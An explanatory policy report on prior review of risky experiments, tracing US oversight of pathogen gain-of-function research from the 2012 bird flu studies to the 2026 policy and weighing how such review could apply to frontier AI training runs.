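# Prior review of risky experiments, applied to frontier AI training runs

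## What prior review is, and the stages at which an AI model could be reviewed

In prior review, someone with the power to stop or change a planned project examines that project before it starts. Hospital ethics boards do this for medical trials. Since 2012 the United States has tried to do it for a small class of experiments on dangerous pathogens. Officials and scientists review each proposal individually before the laboratory receives federal money. The reasoning is that it is too late to refuse a project once an engineered virus exists, because the virus could already escape or be obtained by someone who would misuse it.

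Large AI models raise a similar worry. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, comes out of a long and costly computation that a company plans well ahead, so somebody could review the plan and refuse it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketches how governments might introduce such a review in steps. Companies would at first notify the government of a planned computation, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval for particular computations, as they would for "certain high-risk biological experiments or rocket launches". Belfield makes the comparison in passing, but the pathogen reviews have a track record, so we can check how far it holds.

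### How prior review differs from other controls

Standing safety rules apply to everyone who does a certain kind of work, whatever the project. For US pathogen laboratories, they include a federal manual of good practice and the regulations on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government oversees. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, mentions both. A laboratory can follow all these rules and still plan an experiment that nobody should do, and prior review is meant to catch such experiments before they start.

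A licence is granted to an organisation, so an airline with an operating licence does not go back to the regulator before each flight. An AI developer with a similar licence could start training its next model without outside review. Testing a finished product, such as crash-testing a new car, has the advantage that testers can measure the product itself. Much of what AI companies call safety evaluation is testing of this kind.

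Liability applies after the harm, when the injured party sues. The threat of damages should make companies careful, but few people think it is enough for the worst cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants regulation in addition to existing product liability and rejects relying on either alone. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Amodei, agrees with him on this.

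The argument for prior review is that some harms cannot be undone or compensated for. No court can recall a pandemic virus, or a stolen model that the thieves have already copied. The main arguments against it are that every project in the class has to wait, including the harmless ones, and that the reviewer has to decide from a forecast, which may be wrong.

### Terms from pathogen research

GAO describes gain-of-function research as a broad field in which scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of it raises no special concern. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life-science work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The danger may come from a published method as much as from a microbe. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen is one that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent, and that could then spread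 widely and cause severe disease. Policies from 2012 and 2014 covered DURC. A 2017 policy, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), added department-level review of work on enhanced pathogens before it was funded. A 2024 policy merged the two systems and introduced the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPP).

On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), or "2026 policy", replaced all of these. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven outcomes include greater transmissibility and the rebuilding of an extinct pathogen. Case-by-case review is now for borderline work that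 might fit the definition. A single independent body reviews that work and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable.

Any such system needs a trigger, meaning a rule for which projects must be reviewed, and someone to apply it. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist leading the project applies it first, by attesting in writing whether the proposal fits the definitions. The institution and the funding agency then check the answer. Relying on researchers or developers to declare that their own project needs review is called self-flagging.

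The 2026 policy would not work for AI as it stands. It is enforced through federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping the research at all US institutions would take new legislation. Companies fund frontier AI models themselves, so a reviewer would need another way to enforce its decisions. Belfield suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution on the government's list of concerns takes part. A company could therefore train a model that designs pathogens in software without breaching the policy. The restrictions would apply once someone sought federal money to build the design in a laboratory.

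### How a company makes a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The values of these parameters are the model's weights, and a training run is the computation that produces them.

The first stage is planning, when the company chooses the model's size, training data, budget and chip cluster. Researchers then train much smaller models on variants of the training method and extrapolate from the results. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's account of a conversation with an Anthropic researcher, describes how researchers pass useful experiments up to the people who decide on the big runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its chips. Companies therefore already review their own training plans, mainly to find out whether the model will be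 good enough to justify the expense.

Pre-training comes next and takes weeks or months. The model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. The average prediction error is called the loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Engineers also save checkpoints during pre-training, which are copies of the unfinished model that they can return to or test.

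In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and with making them helpful, honest and harmless. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training therefore lacks much of the finished model's skill and nearly all of its safeguards. A reviewer cannot infer these from the loss figure, which does not depend on post-training.

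A model's first use is often internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of it inside the company, before or without release. This use can include AI development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly taking part in building their own successors. The next stage is release, either through a service that the developer controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Later updates may add further training or new tools, so the model people use a year later may differ considerably from the one testers examined.

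### How to estimate training compute

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is one of the few things an outsider could know in advance. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common approximation for pre-training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction from one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

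6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

For comparison, Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish the example in about a month. (Many models route each token through only part of the network, and then only the parameters in use for that token count.)

Both inputs are in the company's plan before training starts, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. This is why there is interest in compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

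The estimate has become less informative, however. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now rely much more on post-training, synthetic data and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. These methods can use a lot of compute and add a lot of capability, but regulators' counts often miss them. A frontier model also doesn't have to be as big as the example. In a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. The largest may still have used more.

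### Where a reviewer could say stop

Each step in making a model offers a different decision, on different evidence.

| Stage | What a reviewer could inspect | What "stop" would mean | Harm already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Intended size, data and compute; security and testing plans; results from earlier models | The project does not begin | None from this model |
| Small trial runs | Small models, their loss, forecasts for the large one | The large run does not begin | Little, unless the recipe itself leaks |
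| Pre-training | Checkpoints and the loss so far | The run halts, and the company keeps or deletes the checkpoint | Theft or leak of a partly trained model |
| Post-training | A model that can carry out tasks; test results; training logs | Training halts or goes back to an earlier checkpoint | Theft; harmful actions if the model has access to real systems |
| Internal deployment | The working model and records of how staff use it | Staff lose access | Damage through company systems; misuse by insiders; theft |
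| Release | Test results, safeguards, the company's case for release | The company delays, limits or cancels release | Everything above; once weights are public, nobody can recall them |
| Later updates | The changed model, incident reports, records of public use | The company withdraws the update or the model | Misuse by the public, already under way |

At each later stage in the table, a reviewer has more evidence, but a refusal can prevent less of the harm. A reviewer at the planning stage could prevent all of it but has only forecasts to go on. A reviewer just before release has a model to test, but by then the company has had it for some time and someone may have stolen it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices for companies to consider, points out that a high-risk model can do harm before release through a leak, a theft or internal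 deployment. It therefore recommends risk assessments before development as well as before deployment, though it says reliable assessments are difficult to produce.

Whether a check counts as prior review depends on how the project is defined. Examining a model in the week before launch is prior review of the release, but it comes too late to be prior review of the training run. The word "pre-release" in policy documents can hide this difference.

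Some companies have set their own stopping points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These commitments show that developers consider it feasible to stop in the middle of training. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop, because the company applying the rule would also be set back by obeying it.

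An outside reviewer would need some way to see the evidence. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators have to produce safety cases, and Belfield suggests that AI developers might submit one before a frontier training run. Another option is an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside the company. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such access helps a reviewer judge, but prior review in the sense used here also requires the power to stop a run, which access alone does not provide.

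### What governments do now, and what evidence there is

No government appears to have run a system for approving individual training runs. In the United States, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described a voluntary framework for evaluating models before public release, and reported doubts about how voluntary it was. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but its commitments are also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). That November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law that still listed risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators as measures to be legislated. In Britain, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected a national law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest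 models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The evidence on the EU and China is older. In 2024, Belfield discussed both and treated approval of individual runs as a possible later step beyond notification and the sharing of test results.

Prior review has no working example in AI, so the pathogen reviews are the closest thing to a trial of it. How useful they are as a guide depends on the answers to four questions. Who does the reviewing, and are they free to refuse? What information do they have about the project? How do cases reach them, given that the people who know most about a project are usually the ones who want to do it? Can anybody judge the danger before the work is done? The last question is the most awkward for AI, because if nobody can, even a well-designed office that had full access and saw every case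 would still be guessing.

The evidence on pathogen research comes from the official record of decisions, the funding pauses of 2014 and 2025, government audits, and experiments that never reached a reviewer. Researchers have also tried to measure how well different triggers for review pick out risky projects, and to predict the abilities of AI models before training. The evidence on AI comes from the first reviews by outside assessors and the US government, nearly all of which examined models that already existed. The remaining material is legal texts and proposals, which can show how a system might work but are not evidence that it would work.

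## How US review of risky pathogen experiments worked, and its four decisions

The US system grew out of two bird flu experiments that had passed ordinary funding review with little thought about misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked a panel to set priorities for flu research. The panel wanted to know how H5N1 might evolve to spread between people, and NIH commissioned several projects to study this. One panel member recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird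 Flu*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2012 *Nature* report.

Two of the projects succeeded. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam mutated wild H5N1 so that it would infect human cells more easily. They then let it evolve in ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, until it spread through the air from one ferret to another. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team mutated a single H5N1 gene and put it into a milder flu virus. Fouchier caused alarm when he presented his results at a conference in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

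By then both teams had written papers for major journals. Government officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, whether the journals should print them. The board had no legal power over publication. In November 2011 it recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 it reversed its position and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It did so partly because NIH's director had told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick way to share the details selectively, so the choice was full publication or none.

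Review at this stage could not stop anyone from making the viruses, and it didn't settle how dangerous they were. The researchers explained in early 2012 that the mutants weren't necessarily lethal to ferrets, which some people had not realised. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, told *Nature* that even the twelve members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy about the uncertainty.

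### The 2012 and 2014 policies

The government issued its first DURC policy on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting. Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), the funding agency did most of the work:

- **Identifying.** Agency staff searched current and proposed projects for any that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or highly pathogenic bird flu, with one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility or a change in the hosts that the agent can infect.
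- **Assessing.** For each match, they decided whether the project met the definition of DURC and weighed its risks and benefits.
- **Mitigating.** They then agreed a plan with the researchers, which could change the experiment's design, add safety measures or test whether existing drugs worked against the altered microbe. As a last resort the agency could classify the work or refuse to pay for it.

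Epstein points out that this policy would have covered the ferret studies. He also calls it shallow, because it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller possible consequences.

The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) moved the first steps of review to universities and other research institutions. The lead scientist had to notify a committee of at least five people as soon as a project involved a listed agent, and say whether any of the seven effects applied. The committee checked that answer and decided whether the project was DURC. Members involved in the project could not vote. The committee had 30 days to tell the funding agency and 90 days to send a draft mitigation plan. The agency was supposed to finalise the plan within another 60 days, and researchers were not supposed to do the work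 until it had. The committee then reviewed the plan at least once a year.

This policy covered some privately funded work, because an institution that took federal money for life sciences had to review all its research on the listed agents, whoever paid for it. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding. Institutions that took no such money were only encouraged to comply. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked for views on widening the scope, and a few respondents wanted to include purely computational experiments. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explained that the policy kept to the 15 agents because this kind of oversight would be new to many institutions.

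The DURC policies were mainly for managing research. Under the 2014 text, the label does not generally mean that scientists should not do the work. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 they supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. The department-level system reviewed four projects in roughly the same period.

### P3CO, step by step

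That second system had a forerunner in a 2013 framework for proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. After the 2014 funding pause, OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) recommended broader reviews across the government. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published its version, *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), that December.

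A proposal first had to pass scientific review. If the funding agency was considering funding it, agency staff asked whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes this screening at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that handled the cases. A programme officer picked out possible cases, and a committee decided which to refer. In its guidance, NIAID instructed staff to include a case when in doubt.

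GAO's 2026 audit found that the committee could let applicants choose between departmental review, changing or removing the risky work, and submitting a new proposal. The screening may therefore have changed projects that never appeared in the record of decisions.

For a project that did go forward, the agency sent a risk-benefit analysis and a mitigation plan to a departmental review group. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS office for health emergencies, coordinated the group. The framework called for members with expertise in law, ethics, security and public health as well as laboratory science, though HHS did not publish who they were. They applied eight criteria:

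1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally efficacious method would answer the same question at less risk.
5. The researcher and institution have shown that they can work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
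6. The researchers can be expected to communicate their results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows federal and institutional oversight throughout the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Epstein calls the second criterion the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, research on it protects nobody, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

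The group could recommend funding a project, refusing it, or funding it only if the researchers changed certain experiments or added safeguards. Epstein thinks some of the framework's wording let reviewers trade the criteria off against each other, because they were told to "consider" them. Another passage seems to rule this out, since a project that failed any criterion was to get a recommendation of "not acceptable". But reviewers already have a lot of discretion when they judge whether benefits justify risks.

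The recommendation did not bind the funding agency, which made the final decision. The agency also chose which cases to refer for review. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had determined that only the funder could award money or attach conditions to it. But Epstein reads the 2017 White House guidance as forbidding an agency to fund anything the department had disapproved. Nobody had to resolve this disagreement, because there is no known case of NIAID funding work that the group had rejected.

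After approving a project, the funder reported its decision to HHS and OSTP, wrote any safety measures into the terms of the award and monitored compliance. ASPR officials said they could also require the funder to tell them about unexpected results.

The framework did not cover natural pathogens, however dangerous, or enhancement that occurred during surveillance or vaccine development. The NSABB had suggested surveillance and vaccine work as examples of what would *usually* not need review, and the 2017 guidance turned them into exemptions. The framework also applied only to research seeking HHS money. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research of this kind was privately funded.

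### The four decisions

ASPR reports four reviews during the framework's life. The table follows ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

| Year of referral | Project | Review group's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; its support has since ended |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
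| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other parts, until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | No funding for any part |

The two projects from 2018 had already passed peer review in 2013 and received funding, but the 2014 pause diverted their money to other research. The review group found no safer way to answer the same questions, and recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. GAO checked the awards and found that NIAID had added terms consistent with the recommendations, including extra reporting requirements. Very little is public about the 2024 project. An earlier version of the official page, ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, adds only that the project consisted mainly of work with enhanced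 pathogens.

The official accounts of the 2019 case conflict:

| | ASPR | GAO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Review group's finding | Enhanced-pathogen parts "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed" | Acceptable with additional risk mitigation |
| What happened next | NIAID recommended removing those parts | A revised proposal used other methods, without enhanced pathogens |
| Funding | NIH funded the remaining parts | NIH funded the revised proposal |

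In both accounts, NIH ended up funding only the flu research that did not involve enhanced pathogens. The accounts differ on who stopped the rest. According to ASPR, the review group rejected it. According to GAO, the group would have allowed it with more safeguards, but it was dropped anyway, so either the funder or the applicants were more cautious than the reviewers. If GAO is right, the group rejected only one project in seven years.

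It is hard to tell which account is more accurate. ASPR coordinated the review and should know the outcome, but its page also covers the 2024 referral, so this wording dates from years after the 2019 decision. GAO wrote sooner, but its auditors describe examining the paperwork only for the two 2018 awards and may have relied on officials' accounts of the third. Both may also be loose descriptions of the same recommendation, since "acceptable if changed" and "not acceptable as proposed" can overlap. GAO's 2026 audit does not settle the matter. In it, GAO summarizes ASPR's page as saying that three of the four projects were modified or trimmed to make them acceptable and that the fourth got no funding. With only four cases decided, the public record should be clear about each one.

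### How much four cases can show

The department's review could make a difference. None of the four projects went ahead as proposed, and at least one got no money.

But if we treat the four cases as a sample and accept ASPR's count of two rejections, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rejection rate is very wide, from about 7% to 93%. Refusing to fund an experiment also does not necessarily stop it. The framework did not prevent rejected applicants from seeking private funding, and ASPR does not report whether the 2024 applicants did so.

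We also can't tell whether the decisions were right. Nobody knows what the rejected experiments would have produced. GAO's 2026 literature review found no outbreak definitively caused by research of this kind, but the lack of a known disaster from the two approved projects tells us little, because any single project would probably have ended safely anyway. The record also doesn't show whether these four projects were the ones that most needed review. Epstein reports that people who had helped to write the policy were quite surprised to see so few projects. The small number might mean that risky work is rare, that applicants dropped it early, or that funders failed to refer it.

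### Which criteria would suit a training run

The criterion about the researcher and institution carries over best to AI training runs. HHS officials told GAO that the review group judged an institution's capacity partly by its history of following safety practices. Someone reviewing a training run could likewise look at how well the developer protects its model weights, whether it kept its earlier safety commitments, and how quickly it could halt the run. The reviewer could assess all of this before training starts, without predicting what the model will be able to do.

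Continuing oversight also makes sense for a long training run with checkpoints, though it could not depend on the terms of a grant. The decision whether to publish the weights or the training method is a fairly direct counterpart to responsible communication.

The scientific soundness criterion would need a different purpose for AI. In grant review, it stops the public from bearing a risk for an experiment that cannot answer its research question. A company already has strong reasons to avoid a training run that won't work, so outside experts would be more useful checking its risk forecasts and planned safety tests. The ethical criterion could apply to AI unchanged, but it gives reviewers little guidance in either field.

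Weighing risks against benefits is harder for AI because a general-purpose model might help with almost anything, whereas a virus experiment is supposed to answer a fairly specific question. Epstein worries that a test based on "potential" benefits could justify any amount of risk if nobody has to show that the benefits are specific and likely. That worry is more serious for AI, because a developer can always say that its model might help cure diseases.

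The "No Blue Sky" principle is a poor fit for AI training runs. The nearest equivalent would be a test of whether someone else is likely to build a similarly dangerous model anyway. Because several companies are racing each other, each could pass by pointing to its rivals. In pathogen research, the likely arrival of a threat is a reason to study it under controlled conditions, but it is a much weaker reason to build a commercial product that poses the same threat.

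The requirement that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative" has the same problem. A virologist can sometimes use a weakened strain or a different method, and the reviewer can check whether it answers the same question. A frontier training run usually aims at greater general capability, so a safer but less capable model is by definition not equally efficacious, and nearly every run would pass. If the reviewer instead counted a smaller model as an adequate alternative, nearly every run would fail, and under the P3CO rule failing one criterion was enough for a recommendation against the whole project. The test could still work for parts of a plan. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the developer could leave certain virology papers out of the training data without losing much that ordinary users need.

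## The funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

P3CO reviewed projects one at a time. But the US government has twice stopped a whole class of pathogen experiments while it worked out new rules, from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2025. The best-known proposal for pausing AI training likewise called for stopping first and using the time to agree on safeguards.

The two pauses are useful to compare, although neither was a controlled experiment. The 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses and allowed exceptions, while the 2025 pause covered almost any disease-causing microbe and allowed none.

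### The 2014 pause

After the ferret studies, scientists doing gain-of-function work on H5N1 had already observed a voluntary moratorium in 2012 and 2013, according to *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress. In 2014, officials discovered a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, including undeclared pathogens in insecure rooms and unprotected workers who might have been exposed. None of these failures involved gain-of-function experiments (NSABB meeting summary, 2016), but they made it harder to believe that a good laboratory would reliably contain an enhanced virus.

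On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause on new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the respiratory route. The pause applied to all influenza viruses, including seasonal strains, and to the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. It did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

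The 2014 pause was only partly mandatory. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that scientists working under federal contracts had to stop, while those who already held grants were only asked to. The government also encouraged privately funded scientists to pause, but could not require them to.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might qualify and asked their lead scientists to determine whether the pause applied. The final count was 21, a figure that NIH's director, Francis Collins, gave reporters in 2017 (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). These projects were a small part of the field; Shea notes that NIAID alone awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year.

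Ten of the 21 projects later received exemptions, five for flu and five for MERS (TheBlaze, 2017, citing the *New York Times*). For each exemption, the head of the funding agency had to state in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that NIH was already letting some MERS and flu studies restart by late December 2014. Almost half the projects passed a test that sounds strict, so either NIH initially paused a lot of work that wasn't very worrying, or it applied the test generously.

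Ryan Ritterson, of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, told the NSABB in 2016 that many scientists had stopped research because they couldn't tell whether the 2014 pause covered it. Some lead scientists also kept trainees off gain-of-function projects, in case another pause delayed the trainees' degrees.

### The risk study and the end of the pause

The government wanted to use the pause to find out how risky the research was. Gryphon spent eight months on a study that eventually ran to about 1,000 pages. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, by the principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), describes the study's three parts: a numerical estimate of the risk from accidents, a partly numerical assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. The central question was how much riskier it is to work with a modified virus than with the wild one.

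The risk could only be estimated in relative terms, because basic data on laboratory accidents did not exist. Suppose that a modification makes an accidental pandemic ten times as likely, and that the pandemic would kill a million people. If the annual risk was one in a billion before the modification, the change adds 0.009 expected deaths a year. If it was one in 10,000, the change adds 900. A funding agency might accept the first increase and refuse the second, but the relative risk is ten in both cases. Someone reviewing an AI training run could face the same difficulty, since it may be easier to argue that a planned model is riskier than the last one than to say how risky either is.

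The NSABB finalized its recommendations in May 2016. It concluded that the only gain-of-function research that needed extra oversight was a small subset likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead, but it declined to list them. Instead, it offered eight principles for judging each case, which became the basis of the P3CO criteria. Casagrande told the board that its draft did not fit well with his study's findings on experiments that help a virus evade immunity. The board also wanted the government to oversee the research that needed extra oversight regardless of who funded it, but P3CO never required this.

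The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when HHS issued the P3CO framework. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) linked the end of the pause to the framework's release. The original timetable allowed six months for advice and three for writing the policy, but each stage took about nineteen months, for a total of 38.

The pause was always meant to end once a policy was in place, and no one had to show that the experiments had become safer. Collins called the new policy "just a way of regularizing the process" of approving such studies. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, called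 it "a small step forward" but thought such a review should reject these experiments.

Kawaoka told CIDRAP that during the pause his laboratory had used a method involving no live virus to look for mutations that help a key enzyme of bird flu viruses work in mammalian cells. It would now propose testing how those mutations affect the virus's replication. So the pause pushed at least one leading group towards safer methods, but the group also ended the pause with a list of mutations to test.

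### The 2025 suspension

The next attempt at reform was the 2024 policy, which OSTP released that May and scheduled to take effect on May 6, 2025, giving universities a year to prepare. The day before it was to take effect, the White House issued Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order directed OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, and to guide agencies in suspending dangerous gain-of-function research at least until then. On May 7, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy.

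The 120 days ran out on September 2, 2025. The replacement came out on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late.

In the meantime, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on June 18, ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It suspended all other dangerous gain-of-function projects, and NIH would not accept requests for exceptions. NIH gave everyone it funded twelve days, until June 30, to check their own work and report anything it had missed.

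By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), a health campaign organisation that opposed the suspensions. In a letter to the White House, NIH listed another 172 awards that could be suspended. A year later, 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

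Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few experts expect a laboratory strain to start a pandemic. The order covered the tuberculosis projects because its definition included making a microbe resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group found this reason given for twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards. It objected that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen.

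NIH's own experts had wanted a shorter list. The *Washington Post* reported that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that staff considered safe. NIH defended him in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said staff were supposed to list every project that could *potentially* meet the definition, but had "inappropriately" decided which ones did. The final decisions would come later, under the new policy. This position is coherent, but broader than the June notice, which covered projects "meeting the definition". It also meant that the length of a safe study's pause depended on how quickly the White House could write the policy.

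The American Society for Microbiology protested to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that stop-work orders had halted tuberculosis experiments of a kind that laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025). Lipsitch, who worried about the executive order's wording, gave it cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

The exceptions to the 2014 pause nearly halved the number of paused projects, and critics of the research could fairly call them a loophole. But the 2025 pause had no exceptions, so officials had no way to release a project they had included by mistake, even when their own experts thought it was safe.

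### What the 2026 policy changed

The 2026 policy made the suspension a permanent prohibition and added a class of reviewable work. The two classes differ mainly in how likely the work is to lead to one of the seven outcomes. Prohibited work has at least a "substantial risk" of one, while reviewable work only "could potentially" lead to one. The US government explains that an outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and not if they think it possible but highly unlikely.

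An experiment moves from unrestricted to reviewable to prohibited as the chance of a bad result rises, but the policy does not set a numerical threshold for either boundary. ASM (2026) called the line between prohibited and reviewable experiments ambiguous. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, raised a more basic objection in the *Science* report, saying that researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict what it will produce.

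The reviewers' task has changed too. Under P3CO they could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. Under the 2026 policy they are supposed to make sure that a borderline project does not qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research. Applicants must plan changes that keep the experiment out of the prohibited class, and safeguards for doing prohibited work do not count. A footnote still calls for weighing the benefits of vaccine and drug research against the possible harm.

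The policy also replaced the DURC policies' list of 15 agents and toxins with a scope based on risk. It covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, and in principle even microbes that damage equipment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new approach as centred on the potential consequences of research. The broader scope closes a gap, since a dangerous new virus would not be on an old list, but it also means many more scientists have to judge whether the policy applies to them.

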